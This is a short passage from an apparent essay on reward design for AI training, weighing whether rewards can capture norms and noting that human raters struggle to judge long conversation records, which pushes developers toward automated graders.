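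The defender seems to be right about what a reward can express, and the critic about how anyone would know whether it does. The new choices are easier, since including varied tasks takes less foresight than naming the exact fact a norm depends on, but they rely on raters noticing the breach. A person comparing two records of 60 messages may have forgotten message 30 by the end. Tang and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to judge such long texts at scale, which is why developers turn to automated graders. Those graders then have to learn from a person or another model that Maya had changed her mind.
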